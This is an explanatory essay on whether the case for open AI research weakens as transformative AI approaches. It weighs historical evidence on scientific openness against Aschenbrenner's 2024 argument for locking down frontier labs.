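# Does the case for open AI research weaken as transformative AI approaches?

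## What openness in AI research means and what is in dispute

Openness in AI research means making work available to people outside the organisation that did it, for instance by publishing papers, sharing code or letting anyone download a finished model. Research on innovation generally finds that open science speeds progress, and that the leading country often gains from it. Some writers on AI doubt that this holds for the most advanced systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the *lock down the labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs should guard their ideas and models against foreign states by vetting staff, dividing knowledge into compartments, isolating computers and keeping their advances to themselves. The dispute is over whether a policy that benefits a leading country over decades still benefits it when the contest may end within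 years.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that only automated scientific research might qualify as transformative without being an AGI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems, which may take months or decades. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, in months or in capability. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best ones, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Hardly anybody would notice a gap of that size in a takeoff that lasted decades, but in one that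 lasted a year, the follower may arrive too late to matter.

### The kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote what he believed to be the first academic paper on the subject. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". In other words, a lab does not sit at one point on a line between open and closed. It has a separate setting for each thing it might share, and no lab has every setting at maximum (Bostrom imagined webcams and microphones that would let outsiders listen in on research conversations). The settings that matter most here are these:

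- Ideas are descriptions of algorithms and findings. Google researchers gave away a large one in 2017 when they published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
- Code is the software for building and running models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, two free toolkits that helped speed up the field, as Paris, Moon and Guo note in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025).
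- Data are the texts, images and other material from which a model learns. Researchers share datasets on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data.
- Weights are the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model. Anyone may download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which makes it an open-weight model.
- Capabilities are what a lab's systems can do and how fast they are improving. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first big stage of training, according to a repost of Axios's reporting, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).
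- Safety methods are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in a paper of 2017.
- Goals are what a lab is trying to achieve and for whom. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible.

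Developers often call a model "open source" when they have released little beyond the weights, a practice that White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) criticised in *The Model Openness Framework*. Somebody who has the weights can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it without the training data and the code that processed them. White and colleagues therefore separate completeness, meaning how many of 17 components a developer releases, from legal openness, meaning whether the licence lets people use those components freely. Anyone can get BLOOM, a language model from a grassroots project called BigScience, but it is not fully open in the legal sense because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Licensing is a bigger problem for datasets, since about 72% of those on Hugging Face carried no licence at all.

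Publishing a paper also differs from publishing code. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna pointed out that readers can seldom reconstruct a program from a paper, because so much depends on fiddly tuning. She concluded that papers and data are more useful to research than code and less dangerous to share. She also suggested that the developers of an AGI could publish the part of the code that specifies what the system optimises for and withhold the part that does the optimising. That suggestion fits modern language models poorly, because their behaviour comes from training data and feedback, and nobody can read it off a short function. But a lab can still disclose its aims without disclosing its methods.

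Safety methods are probably the hardest kind of research to separate from the rest. Bostrom judged openness about them to be unambiguously good, provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. RLHF is a case of such spillover. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, uses it as an example of an idea worth stealing, because a rival who had obtained it before publication could have made every generation of its language models better behaved and far more usable. So a rule such as "publish the safety work, withhold the capabilities work" sometimes cannot be applied, because the same piece of work is both.

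### Why an idea is not like a weight file

The case for lock-down mainly concerns model weights and algorithmic secrets. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that lets a lab get more capability from the same computing power.

Such methods can greatly reduce the computing power a lab needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is an improvement by a factor of about 2.8 each year, or about 23 over three years. A lab whose methods were three years out of date would therefore need about 23 times the computing power to match a rival, if the trend held and the lab learned nothing in the meantime. Aschenbrenner starts from nearly the same rate (half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year) and estimates that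 secrets could come to give a lab the same advantage as having ten to a hundred times the computing power.

Model weights and research ideas leak in different ways. Weights are stored in a single large file on servers that a lab can guard, and a thief has to copy that file. An idea exists in code on laptops, in documents and slides, and in the memory of everyone who works with it. Participants in RAND's workshop of 20 experts observed that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some secrets are too long to pass on in conversation, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are visible from outside whatever the lab does. For example, anyone who has used a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, knows that such models are possible.

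A thief also gains different things from weights and ideas. Stolen weights give an adversary a working model at once, without any research of its own. A stolen idea gives it nothing to run, but it can use the idea in every later model it builds, if it has the chips, data and engineers. Weights therefore lose value when the next model comes out, while a good idea may stay valuable for several generations of models. This is why Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, considered the theft of GPT-4's weights minor and the leaking of methods an emergency. Weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add in a footnote, so a lab that releases its weights also gives away a little of its research.

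### How open the frontier labs are

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that most leading AI developers worked with a high but not maximal degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He overstated the change, but the labs had become less open.

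Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, largely from unnamed current and former staff, that the lab had tightened its rules on publication. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a need to persuade several colleagues before a paper can go out. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. Some papers never appear, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, including some with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models or comparisons that make Gemini look bad. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the report. Both accounts can be true, because the lab could publish hundreds of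 papers and still withhold the important ones. Six months is a short delay by the standards of science, but it is about as long as the gap that DeepSeek claimed between V4 and the frontier.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release.

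Some of the fall in scores comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that Wan's team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. The team also had to collect the information on six companies itself, whereas in 2024 every company had sent in a report. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores are also getting old, since they cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, though Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent. A more basic limitation for the dispute over lock-down is that the index is a poor guide to how many ideas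 companies publish, though a good one to how much they tell the public about themselves. Only three of its hundred indicators come under the heading of training methods, while others cover water use, the pay of data workers and whistleblower protection.

Chinese labs, by contrast, tend to release their models' weights, "for now, at least", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, from July 2026. The article also describes the alarm in Washington over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that still lagged behind the leading American models. Developers that release weights do not necessarily disclose everything else. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company Meta, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 on the index that Wan and colleagues compiled, well below the mean. DeepSeek does publish technical reports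 that describe its methods. When it reported that computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, it said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outsiders could only guess at the rest. One group of analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

### Open results from a closed model

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows that a single project can be open in some respects and closed in others. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, in 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. It also released estimates of the computing power used (on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro) and many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries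 of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. It withheld the model, the model's name and the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had made a similar but much smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

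For a mathematician this is real openness, because a proof can be checked regardless of who or what wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a sign error was found within a day, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more, and that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The release is much less useful to someone who wants to understand the model. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems does not even give a success rate, since OpenAI published only what it considered significant. A little about the method is public. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. A competitor learns from this that one model can do such work without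 many helpers, but not how to train that model.

OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group said that it did not endorse testing advanced problems on proprietary models closed to scientists, and asked the labs to stop, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). OpenAI says it is working to make the model available.

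### Which kinds people disagree about

The dispute is mostly about openness of ideas and methods, and secondarily about weights. Hardly anyone who wants tight secrecy at frontier labs objects to publishing proofs or to a lab stating its goals. A person can consistently favour openness about some things and not others. Bostrom, for example, welcomed openness about safety methods and goals, thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, and worried that open science and code would make the AI race closer near the end. He also allowed that the answer on science and code might change with time, because ideas released long before advanced AI arrives will have spread anyway by then.

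Whether to restrict a model's weights or the ideas behind it depends largely on whom one fears. A terrorist group without a data centre cannot use an efficient training recipe, but it could run a stolen or downloaded model, so someone worried mainly about such groups will want to restrict the weights. Someone worried mainly about a rival state, which has its own chips and engineers, has more reason to restrict the ideas. This division is only rough, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap techniques for improving a model after training could let even individuals get dangerous abilities out of models that are already public. They take no side on which ideas labs should share, and call the wider question highly contested.

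A dispute with much the same structure arose in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model very weak by present standards, for fear of malicious uses. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a bid for publicity. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced such disagreements to beliefs about how bad misuse or concentrated power would be, whether withholding something works when others can rediscover it, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They also pointed out that a lab chooses when to publish and to whom, as well as what, so it can often delay publication or restrict the audience instead of refusing to publish. The argument over lock-down differs from older arguments about scientific secrecy mostly in the third belief, about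 timing. Two people who agree about every risk and about how well withholding works can still disagree about publication because one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

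## Why openness helps a leading country in a long contest

The case for publishing research is strong for someone who expects AGI in thirty years, and economists made most of it without AI in mind. Their argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same knowledge at once. A laboratory that publishes a method can keep using it while a thousand others do the same, which isn't true of a microscope it lends out.

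New work builds on old work, so scientists can attempt more when they can read more of what others have found. When results are published, researchers know which problems are solved and can move on to others. Publication also helps people find mistakes, as it did with OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. And it lets people with different hunches work on the same problem, including many whom the publisher would never have hired. This helps most when nobody knows which direction is right.

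In the last step of the argument, the publisher benefits from some of what outsiders find. It can read about their improvements, hire the people who made them, or buy the products. This is the weakest step, because it only works if the outsiders share their results and the publisher can use them.

### Three claims that people merge

"Openness is good for innovation" can mean that it speeds up science as a whole, that it speeds up the leading country, or that it widens the leading country's lead. Openness can do the first two while slowing the growth of the lead. Suppose the leader makes 10 units of progress a year and its rival makes 8, so the lead grows by 2 units a year. The leader then publishes everything, and its own progress rises to 12 and the rival's to 11. Science as a whole and the leader are both moving faster, but the lead now grows by only 1 unit a year.

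If openness adds *a* to the leader's yearly progress and *b* to the rival's, the leader speeds up whenever *a* is above zero, but its lead grows faster only when *a* is larger than *b*. Openness helps the lead less when the lead is measured in months, because a faster rival covers the same gap sooner. A rival progressing at 8 units a year takes nine months to cover a gap of 6 units, while one progressing at 11 units a year takes about six and a half.

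It is not obvious which of *a* and *b* is larger. A leader usually has more laboratories and better-trained people to make use of a new paper, but a follower has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from the follower.

Over several decades, a country might reasonably accept a smaller lead if openness speeds up its own progress. Its medicine, industry and army depend on what it can do, and the contest has no set end at which the size of its lead decides the outcome. The long-run case for openness can therefore rest on the claim that openness makes the leader progress faster. Anyone who expects a short contest with a winner also needs to show that openness helps the leader stay ahead.

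### What scientists lost after 1914

Scientists who cite the best recent work tend to write the best papers, but this is weak evidence that access to that work helps, because strong scientists may simply know and cite one another. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger explain this problem in a VoxEU column. Their paper, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), avoids it by studying a break in communication that was unrelated to scientists' talent. The First World War split science into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues until 1926.

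The war severely disrupted scientific exchange. Arrival stamps at Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918.

Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals to see how this affected research. The share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to references to research from home, a drop of about 85% from its prewar level. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, so they probably left out the new ones because they had not seen them, not because they refused to acknowledge them.

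The central comparison is between scientists who had relied on the enemy camp's best work and scientists who had relied on their own country's. American biochemists were in the first group. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of the biochemists' prewar citations to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp. American biologists relied on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the enemy's frontier research also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

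War disrupts science in many other ways, so the researchers tested whether these could explain the result. It held up when they allowed for shocks that hit a whole camp or a whole field in a given year, and when they left out the chemists, who were busiest with weapons. It also held up when they went through more than 6,500 obituaries to check whether the scientists who relied on foreign work had simply died in greater numbers.

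The timing is less clear. Citations to the enemy camp's recent work dropped sharply once the war began and reached their low point around 1919, about five years later. Part of that lag comes from the measure, which counts anything from the previous five years as recent. In 1915, most "recent" German papers were therefore prewar ones that had arrived normally. The 30% figure for output is an average over 1915 to 1930, so it doesn't show when output began to fall. Recovery took longer than the break. German journals were reaching Harvard almost at their old speed by 1927, but citations across the camps were still well below their prewar level in the years after the boycott.

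These findings support the claim about science as a whole but not the other two, though people often cite such work for all three. In biochemistry, Germany was the leader and the United States a follower, and American output fell when scientists there could no longer read German papers. This is a strong example for advocates of lock-down. The effect on citations was also somewhat stronger among Allied scientists than among those of the Central Powers, though this concerns what they cited, not how much they produced.

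The evidence conditionally supports the claim that openness speeds up the leader's own research. Scientists in a leading country depend on foreign work in some fields, so secrecy hurts them if it cuts off their access to that work. When war began in 1914, scientists on both sides lost access to each other's work at the same time. But a lab that stops publishing can keep reading everyone else's papers, at least until the others stop publishing too.

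Iaria and colleagues found that scientists with above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below the median. This is partly because they had more to lose, but it also suggests that the best scientists make the most use of the best research. A country with most of the best scientists might therefore gain more from open science than its rivals do. However, the study compared individual scientists and did not test this for countries.

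### Celera's genes and DuPont's mice

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a much milder restriction. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, required its laboratories from 1996 to post each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private competitor, started sequencing in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost its hold on a gene once the public project had sequenced the same gene, and by 2003 the public project had repeated all of them. (This is duplicated effort on a grand scale, although the second pass did set the genes free.)

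Celera's terms covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, for a year or two. By 2009 these genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Some of that gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical interest, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, rather than because of Celera's terms. To account for this, Williams also compared each gene with itself before and after it became free, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the second comparison is close to a natural experiment. Overall, she estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

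Publications on a gene rose in the first year after it became free and stayed at about that level. The genes that became free in 2003 soon had as many new papers a year as the others, but knowledge of what they do lagged for years. Williams could not rule out that one extra year of restriction had permanently set research back by a year. Genetics favours quick results, because getting from a finding about a gene to a validated test may take only weeks or months.

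Licence fees did so much damage because a drug company with a promising test and the owner of the gene can fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from one. The owner does not know what the test costs to develop, so it may ask too much. A company that does its research before negotiating also has little bargaining power once it has spent the money. AI labs that kept their methods secret and licensed them to trusted partners would run into the same difficulties.

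After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its own target forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought the competition was the reason. Williams did not try to measure whether the prospect of exclusive rights sped up the sequencing more than the rights slowed later work. Drug companies clearly valued a two-year head start, since they reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for data they knew would be free by 2003. "They didn't want to wait for it," said Craig Venter, Celera's leader. The case therefore supports openness as a policy for science as a whole, but it offers no evidence that publishing helped any one competitor.

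Research on genetically engineered mice supports the same conclusion. DuPont held rights over some of the mice that other scientists wanted for their experiments. Fiona Murray and her co-authors matched mice to the papers that described them, then compared papers on mice covered by DuPont's rights with papers on mice that weren't. When the restrictions ended, citations to the affected papers rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others, according to Williams, who notes that this is close to her own result. Murray's team also found that such rights reduce the variety of experiments scientists try, which directly supports the idea that openness lets people explore more directions. Williams doesn't say how soon the citations rose, so her account of the mice doesn't help answer the question of delay. Citations also show only that other scientists used the work, not whether DuPont or anyone else gained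 something in return.

All three studies compare research that a restriction affected with research that it did not, which may overstate the loss even for science as a whole. If some scientists moved from Celera's genes to free ones, or from one kind of mouse to another, the comparison counts the move as a loss although they were still doing research, and the true loss to science is smaller than the reported figure. The loss is unlikely to be zero, since American biochemists could not easily become biologists, but "20 to 30%" is not an estimate of how much secrecy slows a whole field.

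None of the three deals with secrecy that a government imposes for its own protection either, as the United States did with some patents in the Second World War.

### How long the benefit takes to come back

The delay that matters to a leader is the feedback delay, the time before a publisher benefits from what outsiders build on its published work. None of these studies measured it. Williams showed that outsiders can respond within a year, but the feedback delay also includes the time they take to finish something useful and the time the publisher takes to find out about it and use it.

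Two cases discussed by Iaria and colleagues suggest how long science can take to become technology. In the 1920s and 1930s, Hans Berger laid the scientific foundations for recording the brain's electrical activity, and one American patent for a machine to monitor such recordings dates from 1972. After the First World War, the United States made German patents available to American firms through compulsory licences, and Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that this increased patenting by American inventors in the 1930s. The second case raises another problem for a leader, because the released knowledge benefited the Germans' competitors.

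AI researchers can often test someone else's idea on a computer soon after reading about it, so the evidence from gene research is probably a better guide than the evidence from patents. But even a delay of one or two years would take up much of a three-year contest, though it would matter little in a thirty-year one.

### The policy case and the missing end date

Those who argue for scientific openness towards China today appeal to national interest rather than goodwill. In *The Trap of Securitizing Science* (2024), published in Issues in Science and Technology, Tommy Shih and Caroline Wagner asked whether security rules might hold back the research that makes a country competitive. Wagner and Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese technology, then proposed an alternative called "smart openness" in the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025). They would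 forbid joint research in a few fields such as hypersonic weapons, allow it with safeguards in others, and allow it by default in fields such as seismology. China would have to give American researchers as much access as Chinese researchers get in the United States.

Simon and Wagner argue that the United States benefits from scientific contact with China. Contact helps it attract talent, and a 2020 government analysis found that nearly one in five American patents in AI and biomedicine had a Chinese-born co-author. It also lets the United States see what Chinese laboratories are doing before the results appear in products, gives it a say in technical standards, and helps its companies find more suppliers. Separation does not seem to have held China back. The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, with an especially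 steep drop in work on neural networks. Over the same period, China overtook the United States in its contribution to the most-cited 1% of papers.

This is good evidence that China no longer depends on American co-authors. It is weaker evidence about the effects of locking down research, because Chinese scientists could read American papers the whole time, as the Quincy Institute paper acknowledges. Shih and Wagner also observe that joint American and Chinese papers attract more citations than either country's own, but this could be because strong scientists seek each other out.

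The argument is strongest where China is ahead. Chinese institutions hold all of the top ten places for chemistry in the Nature Index, a ranking based on papers in leading journals, so an American chemist who loses touch with them loses access to the frontier. American biochemists were in the same position in 1914. In frontier AI, American labs are ahead, though perhaps only by months, and they have less to learn from open exchange than the labs behind them. Simon and Wagner say that openness preserves American leadership, but most of their evidence is about America's own progress, not the size of its lead.

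Someone who expects AGI within a few years could accept nearly all of this and still want the labs to stop publishing, because most of these benefits take a long time to arrive. Foreign students take years to become inventors and founders, and a country benefits from influence over standards throughout the life of an industry. If the contest is decided sooner, a country that gives its rival a useful method today may lose its lead before it sees those benefits. A view into the rival's laboratories is valuable even in a short contest, but a country can get some of that by reading the rival's papers without publishing its own.

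Smart openness already partly allows for this objection. Wagner and Simon (2026), who advocate openness, sort scientific fields into green, yellow and red in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*. One of their conditions for green is "long-term horizons for application", which cosmology and palaeontology easily meet. They provisionally put AI and machine learning in red, the category for national or classified work, although in 2025 they had suggested a middle category for AI methods with possible military uses. They add that theoretical machine learning and language processing might belong in yellow or green once experts have divided up the field. The list, which they drew up with some help from the chatbot Claude, is meant as a starting point for discussion and covers joint research rather than publication.

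The objection holds only if the predicted end date is roughly right. A country that closes its research for a three-year race may find that the race lasts thirty, and reopening would not quickly undo the harm. The genes that Celera held for an extra year had still not caught up by 2009, when Williams's data end. The boycott of German science ended in 1926, but at the end of the decade scientists in the two camps were still citing each other's new work less than they had before the war.

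## The 2024 argument for locking down frontier labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024, predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, by 2030. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, according to the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). He had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security. He launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis), so he had a financial interest in the forecast. He said he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip (Aschenbrenner, 2024).

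He does not number his premises, but the case for lock-down in Situational Awareness and its companion chapters comes to this:

1. AGI is a few years away.
2. Superintelligence will follow quickly and will decide military competition between states.
3. A few labs in San Francisco and London are discovering the necessary methods now.
4. Academic researchers outside those labs add little.
5. Without much stronger security, China and other rivals will get the methods, and later the weights.
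6. The labs can protect both at a tolerable cost, if the government helps.
7. A larger lead leaves more time to make superintelligence safe.

He concludes that the United States must lock down its labs at once.

### From AGI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner got his date by extending a trend. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compared the abilities of GPT-2 (2019) to those of a preschooler, and the abilities of GPT-4, about four years later, to those of a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size, he reasoned, would take AI to the level of an expert researcher by 2027. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argued that automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress in methods, which he put at five or more orders of magnitude (a factor of at least 100,000), into less than a year. He considered several possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for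 experiments, and judged that none would definitely slow this progress.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military consequences of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of AI scientists would get through decades of weapons research in that time. The leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He thought a lead of a few months might suffice if the takeoff was fast enough. He contrasted this with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles,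 where a country can fall behind and make up for it in other areas.

### Why he put ideas before weights

In 2024 the labs were running short of text to train their models on, a problem known as the data wall. Aschenbrenner expected them to overcome it with new methods such as synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A rival without those methods would be stuck however many chips it bought. The labs were then developing these methods, so he thought they needed protection years before weights did. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026.

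Aschenbrenner argued that model weights would matter most once a model could do AI research itself. A country that stole such a model, even one that had been far behind, could start its own intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement he expected once AI did the research. Secure data centres need new hardware and years of preparation. Because he expected AGI in three or four years, he thought work on them had to start immediately as well.

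His estimate that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power depends on how far ahead American labs would be if nothing leaked. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that advantage would take two to four years to build up. But he also expected gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. If those gains were about as large, a lead of one to two years would be enough. For comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs by perhaps a factor of three.

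Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese labs already had most of the know-how needed to use stolen methods. They knew how to run large training jobs, which is where most of the unwritten skill lies, and he thought somebody could explain the rest in an hour's call. He also thought that China needed only to match US methods. Over the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, so it might build larger data centres and win with the same ideas. This makes leaks much more serious than they would be if the two countries could build equally fast. He therefore accepted some loss of speed for the sake of security, arguing that 90% of the present pace was better than losing the whole advantage.

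Aschenbrenner thought the lead mattered for safety too, because developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff to make sure that a system was under control. A country could stop that long and stay ahead if its lead were one to two years, but not if it were one to two months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous uses.

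### What he does not say about innovation

Aschenbrenner does not discuss innovation studies by name. He comes closest in a footnote in *IV. The Project*, where he asks his "Progress Studies brethren", people who study what makes science and economies advance, how to make a government AGI project effective. He does not ask them whether secrecy would slow the project down.

The contrast between a long contest and a short race is therefore a reconstruction of why the usual case for open science would fail if his premises were true. On those premises the leader gains almost nothing from publishing, because outsiders contribute little and the contest ends before the leader can use much of what they do contribute. The rival gains a great deal, because it gets the methods it lacks and can run them on bigger computers. (Bostrom had already separated the short-term effects of openness from the long-term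 ones in 2017.)

The reconstruction fits what Aschenbrenner says about older technology. He was happy for developers to release models a couple of years behind the frontier so that the benefits could spread, and he expected private companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence after the dangerous period. His historical example, the 1940 decision by physicists in America to withhold a graphite measurement from Germany, also involved secrecy that lasted only a few years.

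His evidence that outsiders add little is thin. In the lock-down chapter, it is only a remark in brackets that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant" to progress at the frontier. He had worked at a frontier lab and may well have been right, but he had also just explained that the labs had stopped publishing. Academics can hardly improve the latest methods if they cannot see them, so secrecy may partly explain their irrelevance.

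### What survives without each premise

Guarding weights requires fewer premises to justify than guarding ideas. If academics contributed a lot, the case for protecting weights would be unaffected, because a lab can lock up a file and still publish papers. But secrecy about methods would have a drawback in that case. It might still be justified if publication helped the rival more than the leader, but Aschenbrenner never compares how much it would help each.

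The urgency of his conclusion comes almost entirely from how soon he expects AGI. If AGI were thirty years away and everything else on his list were true, today's methods would be long out of date by the time it arrived, rivals would have had decades to find them independently, and the damage that secrecy does to research would have had time to build up. A country would still need to guard the weights of an AGI once it had one, and it might begin preparing some years before.

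If superintelligence mattered only about as much as stealth aircraft, the labs would still want to keep out commercial thieves, and governments would want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Those aims justify good security, but not making researchers work in sealed rooms and limiting their freedom to leave, which Aschenbrenner thought necessary against a determined state.

Locking down the labs also achieves little if the decisive methods come from elsewhere, or if rivals discover them independently. Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires both that China could steal the methods and that it could not soon invent them. He argues for the first claim at length but mostly assumes the second, on the grounds that Western labs had made all the recent breakthroughs. If a rival would reach the same idea unaided six months later, perfect secrecy gains six months, and the value of that lead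 depends on how fast the takeoff is.

If the labs cannot keep secrets without sacrificing too much, the United States would do better to rely on other advantages, such as chips. Labs might also be able to protect weights but not ideas, in which case only the argument for protecting weights would remain.

Someone who worries mainly about misalignment needs the claim about safety to accept the argument, unlike someone who cares only about which country wins. They must also assume that American labs won't race one another, because such a race would leave no time for caution even with a lead over China. This was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the leading labs to merge into a government project, in which a single chain of command could decide to slow down.

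### Kannegieter and the 2027 date

The essays quickly reached readers outside the field. On 23 June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed the leak within 12 to 24 months among his main predictions. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published that August by the law and security website Lawfare, is the early criticism most directly relevant to lock-down.

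Kannegieter spent most of the article arguing that AGI would not arrive by 2027. He said that language models could not reason, that they made up facts too often to do research, and that high-quality public training data might run out by about 2028. One of his best pieces of evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the top model had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. That evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. Aschenbrenner's forecast about GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, did better. In 2024 the best model he mentioned scored 60%, and he expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. By May 2026 a Google model had reached 94.3%, according to Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.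 These high scores remove much of Kannegieter's case against AGI by 2027, though they don't prove that it will arrive by then.

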